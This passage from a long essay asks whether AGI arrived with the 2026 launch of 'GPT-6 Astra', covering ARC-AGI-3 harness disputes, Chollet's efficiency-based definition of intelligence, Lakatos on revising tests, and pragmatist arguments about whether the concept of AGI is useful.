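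### Facts, standards and a word

Some of these disagreements are about what the systems can do, and experiments can settle them. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who runs Leiter Reports, says language models decide legal cases like students rather than judges. Judges sometimes decide on grounds of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, and models learn from the opinions. Researchers could test this by training some models on what judges say off the record and comparing how well they and the original models predict real decisions. If the extra training helped a lot, the original models had lacked information. A commenter who replied to Leiter thinks this would be ignorance, not a lack of intelligence.

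Experiments on performance could not settle other disagreements, because these are about the standard for attributing a mind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a numerical example from the related debate over consciousness. In its model, an optimistic reading of the evidence about language models gives a probability of 0.793 that they are conscious. If the assessor changes their view about which level of description matters, such as outward behaviour or inner workings, the probability falls to 0.099 on the same evidence. Chen and Maudlin could likewise agree about every test result and still disagree about intelligence, and only philosophical argument could bring them closer.

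The rest of the dispute is about terminology. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which makes people think of C-3PO and Commander Data. It also calls human-level intelligence a loose collection of related abilities, so the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another. Their claim is at least plausible on their own definition, which sets a modest standard of breadth and depth. But a newspaper reader who learns that AGI has arrived will probably expect a machine that can be left alone to do a person's job for a year, and the evidence in *Nature* doesn't show that one exists.

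## GPT-6 Astra and whether a claim of AGI can be tested

Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence before claiming that machines had it. Two executives announced AGI in September 2026 without first defining it, and critics complained that nobody could test the claim. The critics were right about the announcement alone, but anyone can add a definition and a test to it, and some of the resulting claims have already failed.

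### Two announcements

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to one at the press briefing. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". Brockman said in an interview about the launch that he personally thought "we're there".

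Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the claim of AGI as a historical one. The first smartphone began the smartphone era although it lacked most of what phones do now, and Astra may have begun an AGI era in the same way. Brockman did predict that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time. One could check that prediction in a few years, but the result would mostly show how people had come to use the term.

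Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and invested $30 billion in the company in February. This financial interest is a reason to want better evidence than his word, though it doesn't make him wrong. According to Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026), Huang had already said in March that AGI was here, so it's unclear what he thought had changed by September.

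TNW says Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it paraphrases as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter's actual wording, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AGI Society, which runs a conference on AGI, found no particular definition in either man's statement, and that seems the safer reading.

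### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. This table gives some of those tests, with the evidence that was public at the time:

| Test | What a machine has to do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | converse as a person would | results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | create something its designers can't account for from its design | results from earlier GPT models only |
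| Coffee test | make coffee in a stranger's home | no direct test |
| Employment test | do the jobs that people do for pay | no direct test, but 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | complete at least eight of ten hard tasks | none completed, as far as Marcus knew at the launch |

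The society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is an AGI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society separated direct results from estimates, results of earlier systems, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. Much of the case against Astra therefore rests on missing evidence rather than failed tests.

Some of the tests are also poor. Designers of neural networks can rarely explain in detail how a model produced a particular poem, so a language model may pass the Lovelace test too easily. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet in 2024 that included several tasks nearly all humans would fail, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

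AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another model's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped put it into a form that a computer could check.

The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite conclusion, that Astra is an early and barely competent AGI. Forrester's criteria were learning, collaboration and building tools. But its analysts conceded that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable, so Astra seems to meet those two criteria only on a generous reading.

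Similar claims have continued since October. On 20 November an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

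*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, handles the question much better because it tests a claim that could prove false. Mollick first defines AGI as an AI that can do most computer-based intellectual work as well as most human experts. He then gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 hard jobs in several fields, such as starting a business, and concludes that it doesn't meet the definition. He calls it "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. His definition and choice of jobs are open to dispute.

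### Intelligence as efficient learning

The Astra result that people argued about most came from a test built on François Chollet's theory of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill alone is a bad measure, because a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, the contribution of each task is

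generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is an average of this over many tasks. Priors are what the system already knew that helps with the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from the ones it practised on.

Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game. The game has a difficulty of 60, and each player has priors of 10, in some common unit. The first player needed 10 units of experience and scores 60/(10 + 10), or 3. The second needed 290 and scores 60/(10 + 290), or 0.2. By this measure, the first is fifteen times as intelligent as the second, although they play equally well. LeCun's remark about teenage drivers relies on the same idea.

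The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs a series of tests based on the theory. The foundation defines an AGI as a system that could learn everything people can learn "as efficiently as a human". ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

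The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games, and that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This probably means that at least one person solved each game, because OpenAI estimates from the logs of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

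Counting actions measures experience inside the game, which is only part of Chollet's denominator. The designers try to control priors by relying on very basic knowledge, such as what a small child knows about objects. But nobody can tell from the score how many similar games a model practised on during training. The score also leaves out energy use. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain through a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents, while its main Astra run cost $26,098. An AI can therefore match people in one kind of efficiency and be far behind in another, and the phrase "as efficiently as a human" doesn't specify which kind counts.

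### Which score is Astra's?

The best model in March 2026 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives an AI model a task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps any notes the model writes but discards its other reasoning between moves. The "Provider Adapter" harness keeps that reasoning and compresses long conversations to fit in the model's memory.

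OpenAI's launch post used the 99.9% figure, which many reports then compared with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

TNW also concludes that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system rather than to the model, which seems too strict because no model can play a game without some harness. It makes more sense to ask whether the harness supplied anything the model should have worked out for itself. In 1965 Dreyfus could fairly complain that programmers had told their planning program which operations were essential. The adapter doesn't appear to contain such hints about the games. It gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning, and the human testers kept theirs too. A woman who forgot her reasoning after every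 move and had to work from notes would play worse, but we wouldn't treat her lower score as the true measure of her intelligence.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that someone may seem unintelligent on a test only because the procedure is unfamiliar. The 62.7% probably partly reflects this effect. It is still the right figure for comparing companies, and it usefully measures whether a model can pick out which of its thoughts are worth writing down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and by that standard Astra is not yet an AGI.

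Two Stanford researchers have accused AI companies of "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. This explains little of Astra's result, because it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapter at all six settings for how long it reasons. It scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". If that setting turns reasoning off, as its name suggests, the adapter must help in some way besides preserving reasoning, perhaps by keeping a better record of the game.

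Other harnesses warrant more suspicion. Nvidia built one that raised Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level. One would have to know what Nvidia's engineers put into the harness to decide how much of that improvement to credit to Claude.

ARC Prize didn't call Astra an AGI on either score. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect result wouldn't be proof of AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. There is also some evidence that Astra's improvement was uneven, since it scored 61 at launch on a broader index by the company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced.

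### What a claim of AGI predicts

The claim that Astra is an AGI predicts nothing on its own. Combined with ARC Prize's belief about the standard harness, it predicts a score near 100%, but Astra scored 62.7%. Combined with the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI, it predicts that Astra can do most paid work with little supervision. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, is evidence against this, although a benchmark only roughly represents a job. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies to people who refuse to name a test, not to the concept of AGI itself.

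After a failure, one can always blame the test. The philosopher Imre Lakatos stressed in a 1970 essay that this is true of respectable science too. Newton's laws predict a planet's path only together with assumptions about what other bodies are pulling on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was responsible. He calculated its position, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it. Mercury also strayed, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody could confirm. A Newtonian could still have defended the theory by saying that Vulcan was too faint to see, without predicting anything.

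Lakatos accepted that scientists could defend a theory that had failed a test, as long as their revisions predicted something new and some of those predictions came true. He called such a series of revisions progressive, and called a series degenerating if it only protected the theory from contrary evidence.

### Believers who change the test

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. GPT-5.6 Sol had just scored 7.8%, and the company blamed the harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

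OpenAI's objection to the harness was a good revision by Lakatos's standard, even though it looks like an excuse for a low score. If the harness was the problem, similar changes to it should also help on games that OpenAI hadn't chosen and with a model it hadn't yet released. ARC Prize tested this with Astra on unpublished games, and the score rose by 37 points. If the score had risen only on the public games, the objection would have failed that standard.

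Huang's position is harder to defend. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the top models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the month he first said AGI was here. Anyone who agreed with him at the time had to regard the test as irrelevant to AGI, and so can't now use Astra's score as proof of it.

### Sceptics who change the test

Chen and colleagues complained of the habit of finding a new objection each time AI succeeds, which is known as the AI effect. Programmers joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the effect as a paradox of the field, because each success leaves AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved.

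Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of raising the standard for AGI after the fact. He had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, but when Huang made his announcement, Marcus pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. However, Marcus made the bet in 2024, before the definition appeared in 2025, so he didn't invent a harder test after Astra succeeded. He does have two published standards, though, and could avoid suspicion by saying which one would make him concede that AGI has arrived.

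*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats a low score as clear evidence that AI models have far less than human-level general intelligence, but says a human-level score wouldn't be evidence that they have it. These claims are inconsistent, because if failing a test makes AGI less likely, the rules of probability require that passing it makes AGI more likely, at least slightly. Suppose that before the test a system has a 10% chance of being an AGI, that an AGI would pass 99% of the time, and that other systems would pass half the time. A failure lowers the chance to 0.2%, and a pass raises it to 18%. So it's reasonable to give failures much more weight than successes, but not to ignore successes.

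*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another post on the forum, argues more carefully that even a score of 100% wouldn't *show* that a system is an AGI, so the 18% in the example is far from proof. The post also argues that a bad operational definition, such as defining happiness as the number of smiles per day, is worse than none. That warning is fair, but the post still needs some way to tell whether its own forecast for 2030 came true.

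### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice, which a critic could call an example of the AI effect. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which was already available. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, scores started near zero again.

The case for the new versions is that each tested a risky prediction. If models had learned to handle unfamiliar puzzles in general, they should have done about as well on the second set as people did. The designers predicted that they would do worse, and checked that the new puzzles were fair to humans. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten ordinary people attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved it without training. The models' collapse on the new tasks revealed something about them that nobody could have learned from their ARC-AGI-1 scores alone. The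 designers made a similar prediction about exploration with ARC-AGI-3, and the results in March confirmed it.

ARC Prize says it had also expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing humans from AI, even on games that both could solve. In the adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize published this as a failure of its own hypothesis, which people who are only protecting a belief don't usually do.

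One reason to discount the low starting scores, however, is that the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so they would not have released a version that began with high scores. The low scores show that such tasks exist but are weak evidence of how common they are. How long each version stays hard for AI may be better evidence. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019 and was still hard for the best models five years later, whereas ARC-AGI-3 stayed hard for about six months, at least when models used the adapter.

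Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make a test that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This gives ARC Prize's series of tests an end point, so it can't keep replacing them forever without learning anything. But this standard is probably too demanding. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that machine intelligence will stay strange, somebody will always be able to find a simple puzzle that a machine can't solve, even if the machine does nearly every job better than people do, just as machines could set tests that humans fail.

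Lakatos didn't say when to give up on a theory, either. He allowed that a degenerating theory might recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit anyone can defend any theory indefinitely. AI companies and sceptics could set their own limits before the next test opens by publishing the harness they consider fair and the score that would change their minds.

ARC Prize is considering how the next generation of tests might measure open-ended innovation and an AI's ability to improve itself. Hardly anyone can design a better AI system, and most people never invent anything important. A test that required either would no longer measure the gap between machines and ordinary people, so a low score would be a poor reason to deny that a machine has human-level intelligence.

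## Two proposals to judge the concept by its usefulness

A claim of AGI may not be worth testing even if there is a clear test for it. Pragmatists, whose philosophical tradition began in the United States in the 1870s, would ask what difference the answer makes to anyone. Two recent papers judge the concept of AGI by its effects in roughly this way. One concludes that researchers should stop using the concept to guide their work, and the other proposes keeping it as a source of better questions.

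### Peirce, Dewey and the missing inkstand

Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism, proposed in 1878 that people could make an idea clear by listing the practical effects they expect its object to have. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) quotes his conclusion that "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object". It follows that a concept without practical consequences has no meaning, and that two concepts with the same consequences are the same concept.

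Peirce's example was hardness. To call a diamond hard is to say that most things won't scratch it. He then imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anyone tries to scratch it. In 1878 he thought it was only a matter of words whether that diamond had been hard, but he later decided that it would have resisted scratching and that this was a real fact about it. His later view suits AGI better, because a machine can have abilities that nobody has tested. On this view, to call a machine an AGI is to say that it would do the accounts if given them, would learn new software in a week, and so on. If two people agree about every item on the list but not about the label, they disagree only about the use of a word.

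This is a rule about what ideas mean. Judging theories by their usefulness owes more to William James and, much later, Richard Rorty. Peirce disliked what others had done with "pragmatism" and renamed his own view "pragmaticism". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) follows Rorty and proposes discarding whole vocabularies once they are no longer useful.

John Dewey applied pragmatism to intelligence itself. He thought that intelligence is shown in inquiry, which starts when something in a situation is unsettled. Suppose a nurse notices that patients on one ward sleep badly. She suspects the early linen trolley, has it come an hour later, and checks whether they sleep better. She relies on records that other people kept, a porter's remark about the trolley, and a manager who lets her change the schedule. Without these she would solve fewer problems, even with the same mental abilities.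 Dewey pointed out that a mechanic of his time could talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not. Peirce joked that if a psychologist could show that Peirce's faculty of language was in a lobe of his brain by cutting out the lobe, a thief could show that it was in his inkstand by stealing the inkstand.

In 1922, arguing against using IQ scores to rank people, Dewey said that nobody should call one person superior to another without specifying in what. On his account, asking how intelligent a system is apart from any situation is like asking how far away a town is without saying from where. Because he thought every score, including a person's, belongs to an assembled system, he would probably not have been surprised that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended so much on its harness.

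Dewey's account still leaves room for generality. He wanted schools to teach children the habits of inquiry, which would be pointless if those habits didn't carry over from one situation to another. A machine that could inquire well on a hospital ward, in a garage and in a tax office would be generally intelligent in a sense he could accept. But his account gives reason to doubt that a system has a fixed amount of intelligence that determines how well it will do in every situation.

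### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, don't call themselves pragmatists, but they judge the concept by what it does to research. They say that talk of AGI makes six problems worse, which they call traps:

- Illusion of Consensus: people share a word and assume that they share a goal. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang could both announce AGI without having the same thing in mind.
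- Supercharging Bad Science: vague concepts make claims hard to refute. One research team treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming Value-Neutrality: researchers present a goal as purely technical although it depends on social or ethical choices. The example here is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence.
- Goal Lottery: a goal wins because of luck or incentives, not merit. OpenAI's definition of AGI makes economic value the measure of success, which suits a company better than it suits science.
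- Generality Debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", the programmer's term for shortcuts that somebody has to fix later.
- Normalized Exclusion: the people a technology affects, and experts from other fields, have no say in its goals. The paper cites image software that labelled Black people as gorillas.

The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by many routes, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. Companies and funders could, for example, spread their computing power across several approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

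### Which problems would outlast the word?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that AGI makes these problems worse, not that it created them. But the case for giving up the goal depends on how much doing so would help. Suppose every AI company replaced "AGI" with "advanced AI" in all its documents tomorrow.

The image software would have been no better if its makers had called their long-term ambitions something else. It was a narrow classifier that needed more varied photographs and better testing. In the "imagination" case, the vague word was "imagination", not "AGI". Researchers also competed for top benchmark scores in translation and image recognition long before AGI was a respectable goal.

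LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, find a similar pattern in terms such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent". Each has a narrow technical definition and much broader human associations, and writers can benefit from both at once. A "chain of thought" is technically text that a model produces before its answer, but many readers will take it for a record of thinking. This practice would continue even if writers stopped using a single term.

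The concept is more to blame for the Illusion of Consensus and Generality Debt. A speaker can call a system "general" without saying what it is general over, and the paper lists eight things that AI researchers have meant by generality, from the number of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. A developer who had to write "handles routine insurance claims" instead would tell readers what to check. The concept is only partly to blame for the concentration of computing power. The hope of AGI helps to justify the spending, but companies would buy a lot of chips just to sell coding assistants.

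So the argument seems strong for two of the six traps and weaker for the rest. The paper supports it with examples and citations, but researchers could measure the effect by comparing papers that invoke AGI with papers that don't, using a sample of several hundred about similar models. They could count how often each group defines its main terms and says beforehand what result would count against its claims. If the AGI papers did no worse, the traps would be habits of the whole field.

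Blili-Hamelin and colleagues weaken their case by proposing that, if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and companies that want to build AGI already say it is theirs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can answer that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of its users or patients, and that democratic deliberation could deal with disagreements about the common good. This is a good answer for a particular product in a particular clinic, but the goal they want to replace was meant to guide an entire field.

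### What a distant goal can do

The opposing view is that researchers have organised productive work around a shared, distant goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want a unifying vision for the field. The best example is probably DeepMind, now part of Google, which Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build AGI. Its researchers moved from video games to Go and then to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which two of them received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A company that wanted only to sell a product might never have taken that route.

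However, the AlphaFold team also had a specific goal. Every two years, research groups compete to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The distant goal may have helped to attract staff and money, but the team could learn from the competition whether its method worked. A common goal can direct a lot of effort, but not necessarily in a good direction. Researchers had already spent decades pursuing human-level machine intelligence through symbolic AI, while most of the field neglected neural networks.

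The recommendation to pursue many goals also partly supports pursuing AGI. The researchers who first adopted the name were a minority, and a pluralist would have wanted someone to fund them. A pluralist in 2025 can object that AGI takes most of the resources, but can't consistently ask everyone to give it up.

Another way to keep the goal is to define it better. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", modelled on the levels of driving automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the scheme as separating how well a system performs from how broad it is. Leading language models are at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and no public system has reached "Competent AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out the success of such efforts, but they doubt it because "intelligence" and "generality" have cultural associations that no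 definition removes. A headline could easily call these models "AGI" and leave out "emerging".

### Clarify, then invent

Paras Chopra (2026), in *Position: Metaphysical Concepts in AI Should Be Judged by Their Consequences*, would rather make use of the confusion. He rejects both the realist view that science will reveal what intelligence ultimately is and the quietist view that such puzzles are useless. His paper, which the machine-learning conference ICML accepted in 2026, proposes first clarifying what a puzzling word means in ordinary use, then inventing research questions that those meanings suggest.

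Chopra thinks some puzzles arise because a word names a family resemblance. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what all games have in common. Chess has a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't. Tennis needs an opponent, but patience doesn't. Wittgenstein saw only overlapping similarities, like the nose, eyes and walk that different members of a family share. General intelligence could work in the same way, as these four imaginary machines show:

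| Machine | Has broad knowledge | Learns new skills quickly | Remembers for months | Finds out what needs doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes |

Any two of the machines share two abilities, but all four machines have no ability in common. A person who calls all of them generally intelligent isn't confused, even though she can't name one thing they all share. She could still define the term as having at least three of the four abilities. Psychiatrists diagnose major depression similarly, by requiring at least five of nine symptoms, at least one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. Wittgenstein also accepted that people can draw a boundary around a concept for a particular purpose.

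Take the question "Is this system AGI?" and apply the two steps. Clarifying it means asking what the person would do with the answer, and each use leads to a question that somebody could test:

| What "AGI" might mean | Who needs to know | A question to test |
|---|---|---|
| it can do paid work | an insurer | Can it settle last month's claims with no more errors than the staff made? |
| it learns efficiently | an AI researcher | How many examples does it need to apply an invented tax rule as well as a trainee? |
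| it keeps what it learns | a manager | Does it still follow in week ten a correction she made in week one? |
| it finds the problem itself | an investor | Given a failing shop's records and no instructions, does it discover that a supplier is overcharging? |

One system might pass two of these tests and fail the others, and everyone listed in the table would know what to do next. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* similarly suggests testing whether a system can do useful work instead of whether it can fool judges. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. The article also describes school students who avoid certain subjects because they expect AGI soon. An answer about radiography would help a student considering that field much more than an answer about AGI.

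In *AI is challenging what words mean*, Chopra treats "math" the same way. People who argue about whether AI can do math may be thinking of formal proofs, theories that grow out of intuition, or applications.

One could object that the second step changes the subject, because it replaces the question of whether the system is generally intelligent with four others. Peirce would reply that nothing is left to ask once the answers cover every practical consequence. But these four answers don't cover how a system will do at jobs that nobody has tested, and people want a general concept partly to predict that. The table therefore needs a fifth question, whether success on the first four predicts success on an unfamiliar job. If it does, the single word "AGI" is useful; otherwise, it would be better to have a separate word for each of the four.

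A concept can also change when people take it into a new field. *On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof, 2025) defends a view, inspired by Wittgenstein, that accepts several versions of a concept without treating every use as equally good. The paper applies this view to whether generative AI "understands". General intelligence seems to have moved from psychology to engineering in a similar way. Both uses may be legitimate, but an inference that works in one field can fail in the other, as with the bar exam.

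### Brandom and the parts of a conversation

Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, has a pragmatist argument against building a speaker out of simpler parts. In *How to synthesize the traditions of pragmatism and analytical philosophy?*, Brandom (2026) credits Peirce and Dewey with the insight that the norms people follow in practice are more basic than the rules they can state. He adds Wilfrid Sellars's idea that language is a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a shop is shut commits herself to its not being open, and has to give a reason if asked how she knows. A parrot that says "red" when it sees red things hasn't made a claim, because it doesn't understand that red things are coloured or that being red rules out being green.

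In his discussion of AI in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom argues against the view that the ability to use language is an arrangement of simpler abilities, none of which requires language. Long division is an arrangement of simpler abilities. To divide 156 by 12, a child works out that 12 goes into 15 once with 3 left over, and then into 36 three times, so the answer is 13. She only needs to be able to multiply, subtract and follow the steps in order. For conversation to work like this, a creature without language would have to be able to do each part, and the instructions for combining the parts would have to be complete.

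Brandom doubted that anyone could find such non-linguistic parts, because of how people change their beliefs. A man who learns that his train isn't running should revise his view of when he'll be home, and perhaps whether to buy milk, but not his view of the capital of Peru. Almost any belief could become relevant in combination with others, so he can't check them all. Language adds endlessly many irrelevant facts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When Fodor switches on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, but a sensible person ignores this change. Brandom argued that only creatures with language have such facts to ignore, so the skill of ignoring them can't be one of the non-linguistic parts. He thought people acquire this skill through training, not by following a set of steps.

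*A Defence of AI Functionalism against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* replies that creatures without language also have to revise their beliefs as a whole. A deer that smells smoke, for example, changes where it will graze and sleep but keeps its other expectations. If animals can do this without words, a defender of AI can use that ability as one of the parts. The reply seems right, since people, like the deer, ignore fridgeons without ever considering them.

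If a user tells a language model that his train isn't running, it will usually change the dinner plan without revising anything about Peru. The computer that runs the model does only arithmetic and other simple operations, none of which requires language. So if language models really converse, an arrangement of non-linguistic abilities is enough for conversation, and Brandom was wrong to doubt it. He was right about training, however, since nobody wrote out the steps for conversing. He could also reply that a trillion multiplications don't explain what a conversation is, and that he wanted a list of component abilities to explain this.

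Philosophers who use his ideas disagree about whether language models really converse. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think his theory of meaning may suit the models well. It explains what a sentence means by what follows from it and what it rules out, and a system could learn a lot about both from text. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* answers that no behaviour, however sophisticated, is enough for real conversation, because the models lack the standing of someone who can make a commitment. Kublikowski (2025) uses the same notions of commitment and entitlement to argue that human intelligence is distinctive.

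A Canadian case supports the sceptics about current systems. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for the chatbot's commitment, and ordered it to pay the customer.

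But Brandom also holds that such standing is social and depends on how people treat one another. A community could grant it to a machine without changing the machine, or refuse it to one that reasoned perfectly. It therefore can't be what engineers are trying to build. Its absence also hardly matters for many purposes, since an accounting firm, for example, can take responsibility for accounts that a machine prepared, as it does for a trainee's.

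### Useful to whom?

Pragmatists disagree about such cases. *Understanding Understanding*, unlike the *Commentary*, would accept that a system understands if all the behavioural evidence fits that claim. Pragmatists can also disagree about the concept of AGI, because their judgement depends on which consequences they count. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count wasted research and a misinformed public, while Chopra counts the new research that a puzzling concept inspires.

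Their advice is partly compatible, since a researcher could keep all four meanings in the table above, use a separate phrase for each, and never write "AGI" in a paper. Vallor's call to delegitimise the concept goes further, and a pragmatist should support it only if every version proves useless or does more harm than good.

Judging a concept by its usefulness also requires saying whom it is useful to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares intelligence with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which combine praise with description and are interpreted by rival groups in their own favour. Without an agreed rule for applying "AGI", companies and regulators can each promote a threshold that suits them. This vagueness is very useful to someone raising money, but much less useful to a student choosing a career. Dewey thought that people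 who have to live with the consequences of a decision should help make it. A pragmatist therefore has reason to support the call for wider inclusion, even if most of the exclusion has little to do with AGI.

### Measuring AI without the ladder

In August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo, Stephen Cave and five colleagues proposed different measures of progress in *Science*. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by a Cambridge centre for human-inspired AI, explains that they want to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person. They recommend three standpoints, which are easiest to see in the case of software that helps doctors find growths in the colon:

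- Diversity concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for its role. It doesn't matter that the software can't write a letter, but it matters a lot whether it spots the flat growths that doctors tend to miss.
- Partnership concerns whether working with the system makes people more capable, including over the long term. At four Polish clinics that had introduced such software, doctors working without it found growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.
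- Systemicity concerns the effects on society as a whole, such as whether finding more growths saves lives or fills the waiting lists with people who would never have become ill.

These measures would meet Peirce's standard, since each result could change what a hospital does. They also don't assume that AI is advancing along a single scale towards human intelligence and beyond. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that predictions of exponentially growing intelligence depend on that assumption, because exponential growth requires a quantity to measure.

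The proposal has its own problems. People disagree about what benefits society at least as much as about AGI. Loss of skill can take months to show up, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Partnership also presupposes that a person will still be involved. A hospital that wants to know whether the software could examine patients on its own has to compare it with a doctor, the kind of comparison the *Science* proposal was meant to replace.

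## How forecasters answer the charge of vagueness

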